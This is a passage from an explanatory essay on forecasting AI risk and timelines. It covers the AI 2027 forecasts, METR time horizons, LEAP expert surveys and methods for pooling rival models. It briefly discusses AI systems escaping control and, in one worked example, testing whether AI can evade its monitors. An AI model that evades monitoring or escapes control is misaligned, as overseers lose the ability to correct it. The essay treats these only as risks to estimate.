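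One objection is that Soares makes survival look unlikely just by listing requirements for it. If survival needs six independent things, each with a 70% chance, its probability is only 12%. But if all six depend only on whether people are competent, and there is a 70% chance that they are, the probability is 70%. Soares accepts that the requirements are correlated, and says that however long the list is, the chance of survival can't be lower than the chance that he has misjudged humanity's competence. His estimate of ruin remains high because he is pessimistic about that competence, based partly on how governments handled COVID-19.

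The argument would therefore be easier to test as a causal model with competence as a variable. People could look for evidence about competence, such as how companies and governments respond to AI accidents, and work out how it affects all the requirements at once. The model would also need a variable for whether an AI system that escapes control can defeat humanity. One reader complained that Soares's essay takes this ability almost for granted and never states it as a premise.

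The disagreement over which of the two structures to use is partly about what safety requires. A reviewer of Carlsmith's report thought it made the risk look too low because it focuses on how we might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how we might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. MTAIR's team mentioned the reply that humanity got through earlier threats without ever reaching such a state. They proposed building both kinds of model and comparing them in detail, but the program contained only Carlsmith's.

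### Biological anchors

The contrast between weighting rival assumptions and extending one mechanism is clearest in models of when advanced AI will arrive. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to a human brain, and when developers could afford it. Cotra weighted several possible answers, known as biological anchors. A low one was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and a high one was the computation that the nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors performed. At most one anchor can be the right amount. The resulting median arrival date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

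Forecasters can update a mixture of this kind by elimination. If developers use as much computation as the low anchor requires and nothing remarkable happens, that anchor loses weight and the forecast moves later. As with Models A and B, forecasters need the weights to make this change, not just the median of 2050.

Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model kept the brain comparison and added a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems. With Davidson's original settings, it predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computation and algorithms then improved faster than expected. According to AI Futures Project, entering the new data moves the prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Because the model had separate inputs for computation and algorithms, people could correct them without changing the rest.

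### *AI 2027* and the model that followed

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used a similar feedback loop but presented it as a story with dates and quantities. They wrote two separate endings, a race and a slowdown, that branch from roughly the same premises. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their medians were somewhat later. Lifland, one of the writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, because vague statements are more likely to be true but specific ones are also valuable. The details make the exact story unlikely, but they also let readers see which parts turn out to be wrong.

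The forecast behind the scenario relied on time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can complete at a given success rate, such as 80%, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that these horizons double every few months.

In December 2025, the *AI 2027* team replaced the forecast with a larger one, the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, AI systems take over all coding at a leading company. In the second, they match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the team calls research taste. In the third, they improve themselves until they far surpass people in ability. The same equations cover all three stages and relate computation, human labour, automated labour and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

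With typical settings, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. The team traced the five-year difference to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computation and staff | 1 year |
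| Counting the computation that experiments need | 1 year |

The two-year item came partly from the old model's assumption, which the team had not noticed making, that progress in software never got harder, so doubling the research effort would double the speed of progress forever. The old model also had a bug in how it estimated the help that researchers would get from AI systems more capable than today's but short of a superhuman coder. These repairs and additions changed the forecast more than new evidence did.

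This supports extending a model, because the team could find the mistakes and say how much each had mattered. But it also shows that one hidden assumption can move a forecast by years. The old model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Eli Lifland, a co-author of both models, had a personal median of 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. Lifland later thought that 2030 looked better, and made a similar adjustment to the new model's median. So even people who prefer a single mechanism combine its output with a general distrust of models.

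### A parameter worth twenty years

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too much on one parameter, which determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that parameter could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

For example, if AI needs 20 more doublings and each takes five months, the total is 100 months. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 44 months, and even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 50 months.

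METR's simpler model doesn't distinguish research taste from software engineering, so it predicts when AI will automate AI research but not how fast progress will be afterwards. The extra components in the AI Futures Model were meant to predict that speed. In its note, METR also suggested using more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up people's work.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accept that time horizons have huge weaknesses as a basis for forecasting, and add two other methods. Their favourite starts from coding uplift, u, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that u − 1 doubles at a constant rate, so that

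months needed = doubling time × log₂[(u at full automation − 1) / (u now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, estimates that u is now 2, that it must reach 20, and that u − 1 doubles every five months. This gives about 21 months from August 2026, or roughly May 2028. Starting from his rough lower bound for u, 1.04, with the same doubling time would give early 2030. The range from 2028 to 2030 is still much narrower than 2028 to 2049.

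The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Each of the three methods produces its own forecast, and the team combines the forecasts in a weighted mixture. The team has returned to something like Cotra's method, but only for the level of capability at which AI can do all the coding. All three methods use the same equations for the rest of the model. Readers can recover the separate forecasts by running the published model with one method at a time.

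The AI Futures Project found that all three methods gave similar dates, and took this as mildly encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three forecasts were independent. The same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also share assumptions about how fast computation and algorithms will improve, so a mistake in those assumptions would affect every date.

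### What has happened to the predictions

*AI 2027* makes dated predictions, so the pace of real AI progress can be compared with the scenario's. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first put the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later at about 75%. By August, the AI Futures Project estimated 70% to 90%, depending on the measures used. The scenario was right about the automation of coding in early 2026. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects and make acquiring computing power a top priority by mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of that.

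In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo also moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because time horizons had been doubling faster than they had estimated.

The biggest change came in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a METR estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. All the team's forecasters now think that AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. In August, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

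The team could use METR's estimate because their model has a variable for how much AI accelerates AI research. Someone who had averaged published arrival dates could not have used the estimate. The drawback of the team's model is that its forecasts change a lot. In under a year, the team went from expecting a superhuman coder in the early 2030s to expecting a more demanding milestone in 2027.

An average of many people's forecasts would have been steadier, but probably consistently too late, because averaging does not remove an error that most forecasters share. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly every group had expected AI to advance too slowly, except the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. These results concern AI's abilities, however, and are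 little evidence about whether the last steps of Carlsmith's argument are right.

The team also discovered that its members had been answering different questions. Their documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some members had assumed that nobody would. Since August 2026, all their forecasts have been conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically possible. Readers can no longer mistake a disagreement about politics for one about technology, but anyone who wants an unconditional date has to estimate for themselves how much politics will slow AI down.

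### A tree that everyone can accept

An interactive website from 2026 maps the debate about AI doom without asking people to accept any particular mechanism. Its builders wanted a structure that would suit every world model, so they used only statements that are true by the rules of probability. The map divides the future into branches. Either AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely or it doesn't. If it does, most of the danger comes from one AI system or from several. If it comes from one, that system either has an internal model of the danger or lacks one, and if it has one, it either expects the catastrophe or causes it by mistake. At each division,

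P(catastrophe) = P(first branch) × P(catastrophe in first branch) + P(second branch) × P(catastrophe in second branch)

People enter their own numbers, and the site shows which differences matter most. In one comparison, person A puts the risk from several AI systems at 10% and person B puts it at 15%. Adopting B's figure would raise A's estimate of overall risk by 2.2 percentage points. This implies that A assigns about 44% probability to worlds where several systems are the main danger, since 0.44 × 5 is 2.2.

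Two people's risk estimates can also move further apart when they agree on one of the inputs. Suppose one person reaches a risk of 0.40 by multiplying 0.8 by 0.5, and another reaches 0.06 by multiplying 0.1 by 0.6. If the first person accepts the other's figure of 0.6, their estimate rises to 0.48 and the gap widens. An average of the two estimates would not show the agreement or the wider gap.

The map doesn't require any averaging, and two people can recover each other's numbers exactly. While building it, the group also noticed that they had mostly overlooked the danger that an otherwise well-behaved AI system might cause a catastrophe by accident. But a structure that fits every world model cannot contain the rules on which those models disagree. Readers pointed out that the map leaves out how fast AI will improve, whether current methods of controlling it will keep working, and how governments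 will respond.

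## Expert panels and surveys on AI and its risks

Surveys cover far more people than the models in the previous section but record much less of each person's reasoning. Organisers usually publish the median answer, and some also ask what people expect in particular scenarios. These scenario answers keep more of the information that averaging destroys, but they are easy to misread.

### Discussion without agreement

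Averaging would be unnecessary if forecasters with rival world models could agree on a single one through discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether they could in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over about four months, superforecasters and experts on particular risks forecast threats to humanity, first alone and then in teams that included both groups. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. Discussion barely narrowed the gap.

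In 2024, the institute published a more intensive attempt, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Half of its 22 participants were worried about AI, and their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. The other half were sceptical, with a median estimate of 0.12%. They looked for cruxes, questions that would have answers by 2030 and might change someone's mind about the risk. Neither group's estimates changed much. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of forecasters, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

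Answering a relevant question can leave the gap between two forecasters almost unchanged. Suppose an agency is about to test whether AI systems can evade their monitors. The forecaster with Model A thinks there is a 50% chance that they can, and would raise a risk estimate of 0.40 to 0.44 if they do and lower it to 0.36 if they don't. The forecaster with Model B puts the chance at 10%, and would raise an estimate of 0.02 to 0.06 or lower it to about 0.016. If the systems evade their monitors, both estimates rise by 0.04 and the gap stays at 0.38. If they don't, the gap shrinks only to about 0.34.

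The participants agreed more about the distant future. The worried group put the chance of a broader set of severe harms from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harms might come, and events before 2030 can only partly settle that.

### What a panel's middle answer contains

Since June 2025, the institute has also run a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

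The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. But a quarter of the experts said 9% or less, and a quarter said 30% or more. On questions where experts could give a range, Murphy and colleagues fitted a distribution to each expert's answers and combined the distributions in a linear pool. Using the variance formula from the section on probability theory, they attributed 49% of the total variation to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. They used the pool to show the spread of opinion and warned that it may not be the most accurate forecast.

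A single expert can give weight to several models, so variation between experts is not the same as variation between models. One expert described wavering between "competing narratives", one in which people have overhyped AI and another in which they cling to the idea that intelligence is unique to living things. Suppose an expert is torn equally between Model A, in which auditors catch 10% of dangerous faults, and Model B, in which they catch 90%. LEAP's method would count this as one person's uncertainty. If one expert accepted Model A and another accepted Model B, it would count the same spread as disagreement.

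### Splitting the risk by scenario

In May and June 2026, the panel's ninth wave asked about an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters gave separate answers for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

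| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A single figure between 2% and 10% would have hidden how strongly experts connect the risk to the speed of progress. However, slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by four fifths, because rapid progress may be more likely in worlds where governments are too divided to regulate AI, and slowing the technology would not unite them. The definition also leaves out catastrophes without mass deaths, such as the permanent loss of human control in Carlsmith's argument.

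In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress gives society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a larger one killed 10% of humanity. Models A and B differ in much the same way, over whether institutions learn from failures in time. The split does not separate the experts on this question, so the 10% figure for rapid progress still combines forecasts from people who accept something like Model A and people who accept something like Model B.

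### Why the medians do not recombine

A reader who wants a single overall risk might weight the median for each scenario by the median probability of that scenario. This can give the wrong answer, because the medians may come from different people. Here are three invented experts, with only two scenarios for simplicity:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
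|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Expert 2 | 20% | 0.5% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Expert 3 | 80% | 5% | 7% | 6.6% |
| Median | 20% | 2% | 10% | 5.8% |
| Mean | 36.7% | 2.5% | 19% | 4.9% |

Combining the medians gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, but the median overall risk is 5.8%. Using means does not fix the mismatch, since they combine to about 8.6% while the mean overall risk is 4.9%. Of the experts, Expert 1 fears rapid progress most and expects it least, and averaging each column separately hides the link between those two views.

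The safest method is to calculate each expert's overall risk first and then average the results. Conditional risks can also be pooled correctly by weighting each person's forecast for a scenario by the probability that person gives the scenario, as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* does (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). For the three invented experts, this gives a risk of about 10.5% if progress is rapid and 1.7% if it is slow. Combining these with the mean chance of rapid progress gives 4.9%, the same as averaging the experts' overall risks. This is Raiffa's rule again, since Expert 3 would gain weight over Expert 1 if rapid progress happened.

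The same caution applies to ratios. The median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. Dividing the 10% for AI by this 15% gives AI two thirds of the total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute instead calculated AI's share for each respondent and then took the median, which also came to 67%. The two methods could easily have given different results. If AI progress is slow, the median share was about 30%.

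### A share of votes reported as a probability

Recombining forecasts also requires the probability of each scenario, and LEAP's first attempt to measure this went wrong. In 2025, it asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the first version of the report presented as the probability of rapid progress.

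In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal shows why the probability an expert gives to rapid progress can differ from the probability that a panel will choose "rapid". An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance but think the panel could misjudge it. If the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" when progress is rapid and a 20% chance when it isn't, the chance that it will choose "rapid" is about 36%.

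The actual question was about a share of votes, which complicates matters further. Adapting titotal's example, suppose the expert expects 86% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise. If the organisers score answers by squared error, the best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by their probabilities:

0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

Under absolute-error scoring, the best answer is 20%. LEAP used squared error, so the best answer was a vote share that the expert did not expect in either case. The same answer can come from very different beliefs. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it, or that panellists will choose at random whatever happens.

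It is unclear how many respondents noticed any of this. The question came with more than three pages of scenario descriptions, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. The institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended asking about votes by saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas researchers can count votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the report's co-authors, said the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that some questions need to be scoreable, but suggested also asking people directly how likely they think each scenario is.

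Wording can matter even more when the probabilities are small. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. When they gave odds of one in some number, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. Neither linear nor logarithmic pooling could make up for a difference of that size.

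Some critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the slowest one includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expects AI to stagnate therefore has to choose "slow" along with people who expect steady improvement.

### What economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues used the same scenarios to find out why experts disagree about AI's effect on the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that experts disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become, rather than about economics. If so, economists should give similar forecasts when they all assume the same scenario.

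Between October 2025 and February 2026, the study surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Their median forecasts of annual US economic growth in the five years to 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress, 3.3% under rapid progress and 2.5% overall. Weighting the scenario medians by the average probabilities also gives about 2.5%, because the economists' forecasts were close enough together that combining different people's answers introduced little error.

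Karger and colleagues split the variance of the pooled forecast into variance between scenarios and variance within them, then split each part into individual forecasters' uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. Forecasters who disagree about how fast AI will progress give the scenarios different probabilities, which adds to the disagreement between scenarios. Forecasters who disagree about AI's effects make different forecasts for the same scenario.

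They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

In this example, each forecaster is fairly sure of growth within a scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 otherwise. The difference between the scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance. Disagreement about AI progress accounts for about 11% of the total variance, disagreement about its effects for about 3%, and the forecasters' own uncertainty for the rest. If Cunningham is right, the results should look like this.

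The real forecasts of growth in 2030 look very different:

| Group | Variance between scenarios | Disagreement about AI's effects | Disagreement about AI progress | Individual uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 83.6% |
| AI experts | 6.0% | 14.3% | 0.5% | 85.2% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 10.8% | 0.5% | 88.7% |
| General public | 7.0% | 17.5% | 0.8% | 81.8% |

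The last three columns add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The other outcomes follow the same pattern. Across growth, employment, household income and wealth inequality, the share between scenarios is at most 7% in every group. Disagreement about effects is largest among AI experts forecasting the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, where it makes up 62% of the variance.

A later comparison supports the finding. When LEAP asked similar questions in February 2026, its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in this study. But the median growth forecast for the rapid scenario was 3.0%, slightly below this study's 3.3%.

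However, the scenarios matter so little for growth partly because the economists expect such small effects. Their figures imply that average growth is only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. If they had all expected 15% growth in that scenario, with the same uncertainty as before, about 90% of the variance would have been between scenarios. Karger and colleagues also capped the tails of the growth distributions at 10% to keep outliers from dominating the variance, although some experts forecast much higher growth. This cap reduces the influence of the people who think rapid progress would change the economy most.

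People may also have imagined different things when they read the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent disagreement about economics could really be about how capable "rapid" AI would be. They doubt this explains much, because respondents who departed from the scenario usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

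A variance split is even less informative about catastrophes. Suppose slow and rapid progress are equally likely, with catastrophe risks of 2% and 10%. By the same formula, only about 3% of the variance lies between the scenarios, although the risk is five times as high with rapid progress. The rest comes from not knowing whether a rare event will happen. A government that relied on this figure might wrongly conclude that the speed of AI progress hardly matters.

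### Choosing which worlds to separate

Murray (2026) proposes forecasting in two steps, first estimating which world we are in and then forecasting within it, and illustrates this with growth rates of 2%, 8% and 15%. Someone who gives these rates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 expects average growth of 5.1%. A finance ministry that planned for 5.1% would not be preparing for any of the three. With the separate forecasts, it could prepare a budget for each rate and watch for signs of which budget it needs.

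Karger and colleagues' results suggest that separating forecasts by scenario works only if the scenarios differ in whatever drives the outcome. Economists with similar views on AI progress disagreed about how quickly companies would adopt the technology, how many new jobs would replace the old ones, and how governments would respond. Scenarios defined by what AI can do don't separate these views. For economic growth, scenarios with fast and slow adoption might be more useful.

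For Models A and B, the useful split is between worlds where institutions catch dangerous failures and worlds where they don't. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, comes closer to this by asking about a scenario with pragmatic safeguards in place. The experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes in that scenario, including weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. But safeguards that are in place may not work, and Models A and B disagree about whether they do.

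### A forecast overtaken by events

One of LEAP's early questions, about the Millennium Prize Problems, already has something close to an outcome. These are seven mathematics problems with a prize of $1 million each, only one of which had been solved by 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more.

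In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On the prediction site Metaculus, forecasters in *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* had predicted the next solution to any of the problems for September 2031 and a solution to the Riemann hypothesis for December 2059. Before the proof appeared, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, about an earlier result by Claude on prime numbers,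 had reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself.

The proof does not yet settle LEAP's question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On this reading, there can be no official solution before late 2028. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Someone who knew the rules and correctly foresaw a proof in 2026 should also have given almost 0% for 2027, as should someone who thought AI was useless at mathematics.

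If the question resolves as "yes" by 2040, an expert who said 81% would gain weight relative to one who said 30% by a factor of 2.7. If it resolves by 2030, the experts' forecasts for that date are more informative. A quarter of them gave at least 50% and a quarter gave 10% or less, so the first group would gain weight relative to the second by a factor of at least 5. Either result would be useful evidence about who understands AI's progress in mathematics, but neither would show that the optimists' probabilities are well calibrated, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often.

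The experts' reasons help show which beliefs the proof contradicts. Many experts who gave low forecasts thought that current AI systems could not produce the deep new ideas that such problems require. The proof is strong evidence against that view. Others gave low forecasts for the early dates because of the two-year wait, and the proof does not count against their reasoning. Some experts who gave high forecasts relied on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Press reports later identified the problem as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. These experts were right to expect a breakthrough, but it came from another company, on a different problem.

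Picking one dramatic result can also mislead. LEAP asked 18 questions in its first three waves, and a fair test would score all of them. At least one other result is similar, though. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that AI's time horizon for software tasks, at an 80% success rate, would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The two results are not independent evidence, because the same general progress in AI probably contributed to both.

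Panelists had started to change their minds before the proof. In the eighth wave, they again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual ratings changed much more than these averages, with about 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

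The eighth wave also asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined roughly as AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, not 50%.

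### What the proof says about Models A and B

A breakthrough in mathematics can raise the average risk estimate without favouring either model. Suppose both models give rapid AI progress a 50% chance. In Model A, the risk of catastrophe is 0.60 if progress is rapid and 0.20 if it is slow, which averages to 0.40. In Model B, the risks are 0.03 and 0.01, which average to 0.02. If the breakthrough was three times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, the chance of rapid progress rises to 75% in both models. Model A's risk becomes 0.50 and Model B's becomes 0.025. The average of the two models rises from 0.21 to about 0.26, although each still has a weight of one half.

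The weights would change if people who accept Model A had already expected faster progress. Suppose Model A gives rapid progress an 80% chance and Model B gives it 20%. The proof then raises Model A's weight from 0.50 to 0.65. But Model A would gain this weight for correctly predicting AI's abilities, when the dispute is about whether institutions catch failures. In an extended model with separate variables for the speed of progress and the quality of detection, the proof would raise the probability of rapid progress. It would change the forecast for detection only if the model linked the two, for example by assuming that more capable systems are better at hiding.

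## How forecasters argue one person should handle rival models

Survey organisers can publish every answer and leave the disagreement unresolved, but the colleague who finds Models A and B equally plausible still has to decide what to believe about AI risk and what to do about it. Forecasters give conflicting advice, partly because they are solving different problems. Some want the most accurate estimate, some want a good decision, and some want a method that works when there is no time to study the models properly.

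### Deferring to other people

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should usually prefer an idealised consensus of experts to their own convictions, because individual judgement is prone to bias and overconfidence. One of Lewis's examples is day trading, where an amateur bets on a hunch about a share against the judgement of everyone else in the market.

This is a claim about accuracy, and forecasting tournaments support it for questions with known outcomes. On AI risk, the colleague first has to choose whom to defer to, since AI experts and superforecasters gave very different estimates in the 2022 tournament. Averaging the two groups' estimates would again combine incompatible models, and preferring one group requires the colleague to make a judgement about AI.

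Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued against modesty, saying that a consensus can stay wrong when nobody gains from correcting it and that an outsider can sometimes see this. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had confused modesty with following the majority. A modest person can give more weight to the views of well-informed people, but still needs some way to recognise them.

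Deference can also distort the evidence others rely on. Suppose one person announces a risk of 0.40. A second, whose own estimate is 0.02, averages the two and announces 0.21. A third, whose own estimate is also 0.02, averages it with the two announced figures and gets 0.21 again. An equal average of the three original estimates would be about 0.15. The third person's result is higher because the second person's figure already included the first person's estimate, which therefore gets half the weight instead of a third.

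Lewis recommends keeping two numbers, a "credence by my lights" and a credence that allows for other people's views. In an example from *In defence of epistemic modesty*, these are 0.8 and 0.6. The first is usually the better one to publish, because others can average it without counting anyone twice. A reader of the essay reported simulating a similar problem, in which members of a crowd guess a cow's weight one after another and each moves partly towards the average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. Deferring can therefore make individuals more accurate but the group less accurate, unless people publish what they thought before deferring.

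### Capping the influence of one argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, also distrusts single chains of reasoning, but he does not recommend an ordinary average. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts two ways to make a decision. A sequence thinker breaks the question into steps, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker considers the question from several perspectives, notes which decision each supports, and limits the influence of any perspective that seems uncertain, however high the stakes it implies.

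This limit matters most when the stakes are extreme. Suppose an argument implies that one project would do 100,000 times as much good as another. The colleague gives the argument a 1% chance of being right and thinks the first project is worthless otherwise. The first project's expected value is still 1,000 times that of the second. A cluster thinker would give the argument no more influence than if it had implied a factor of ten.

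Karnofsky worries that a single bad estimate can ruin a long calculation. For example, the economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions that together would justify signing up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. He gave each condition a probability of 50% to 80%. If each is 65%, the product is about 1.3%, but if one should have been 1 in 100,000, the product is about one in five million. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models. If one component of such a system differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, its builders would suspect a coding error.

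Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, rather than more correct beliefs. Someone can choose a vaccination charity over one promoting space colonisation without deciding how likely space colonisation is. The method therefore cannot give the colleague a better probability than 0.21, though it could support funding safety research if that looks sensible from several perspectives.

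Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for understanding a subject and believes the world needs more of it. Its explicit steps let other people find mistakes, and someone who understands the causes can make good predictions where past patterns are little help. Karnofsky admits to first dismissing some arguments about global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, then learning that people had researched them more thoroughly than it had appeared. Advanced AI is a case where past patterns are little help, which is a reason to work through Models A and B in detail before capping the influence of either.

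It is also unclear what should count as a perspective. Karnofsky's "outside views" include expert opinion, the record of superficially similar decisions, and a presumption in favour of whatever seems normal. Daniel Kokotajlo has complained that people use the term for too many methods, and on AI risk those methods disagree. Past predictions of extinction have failed, which suggests a low risk, while many experts give fairly high estimates. If each method counts as one perspective, the result depends on which methods the forecaster includes. The presumption of normality also has a poor recent record on AI, since Todd found that nearly every group of forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred.

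### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A model can be wrong even if no known rival is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds about one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

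Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Ord and colleagues split the chance that an argument is sound into three parts:

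P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

If these probabilities are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.99, there is a 25% chance of a flaw somewhere. The forecast behind *AI 2027* had both a mistaken assumption in its model and a bug in its code.

Ord and colleagues think the correction matters little for moderate risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. But that assumes flaws are rare, and arguments about AI risk are much less secure than that. Here is the effect of a 10% chance of a flaw, with a risk of 0.30 if there is one:

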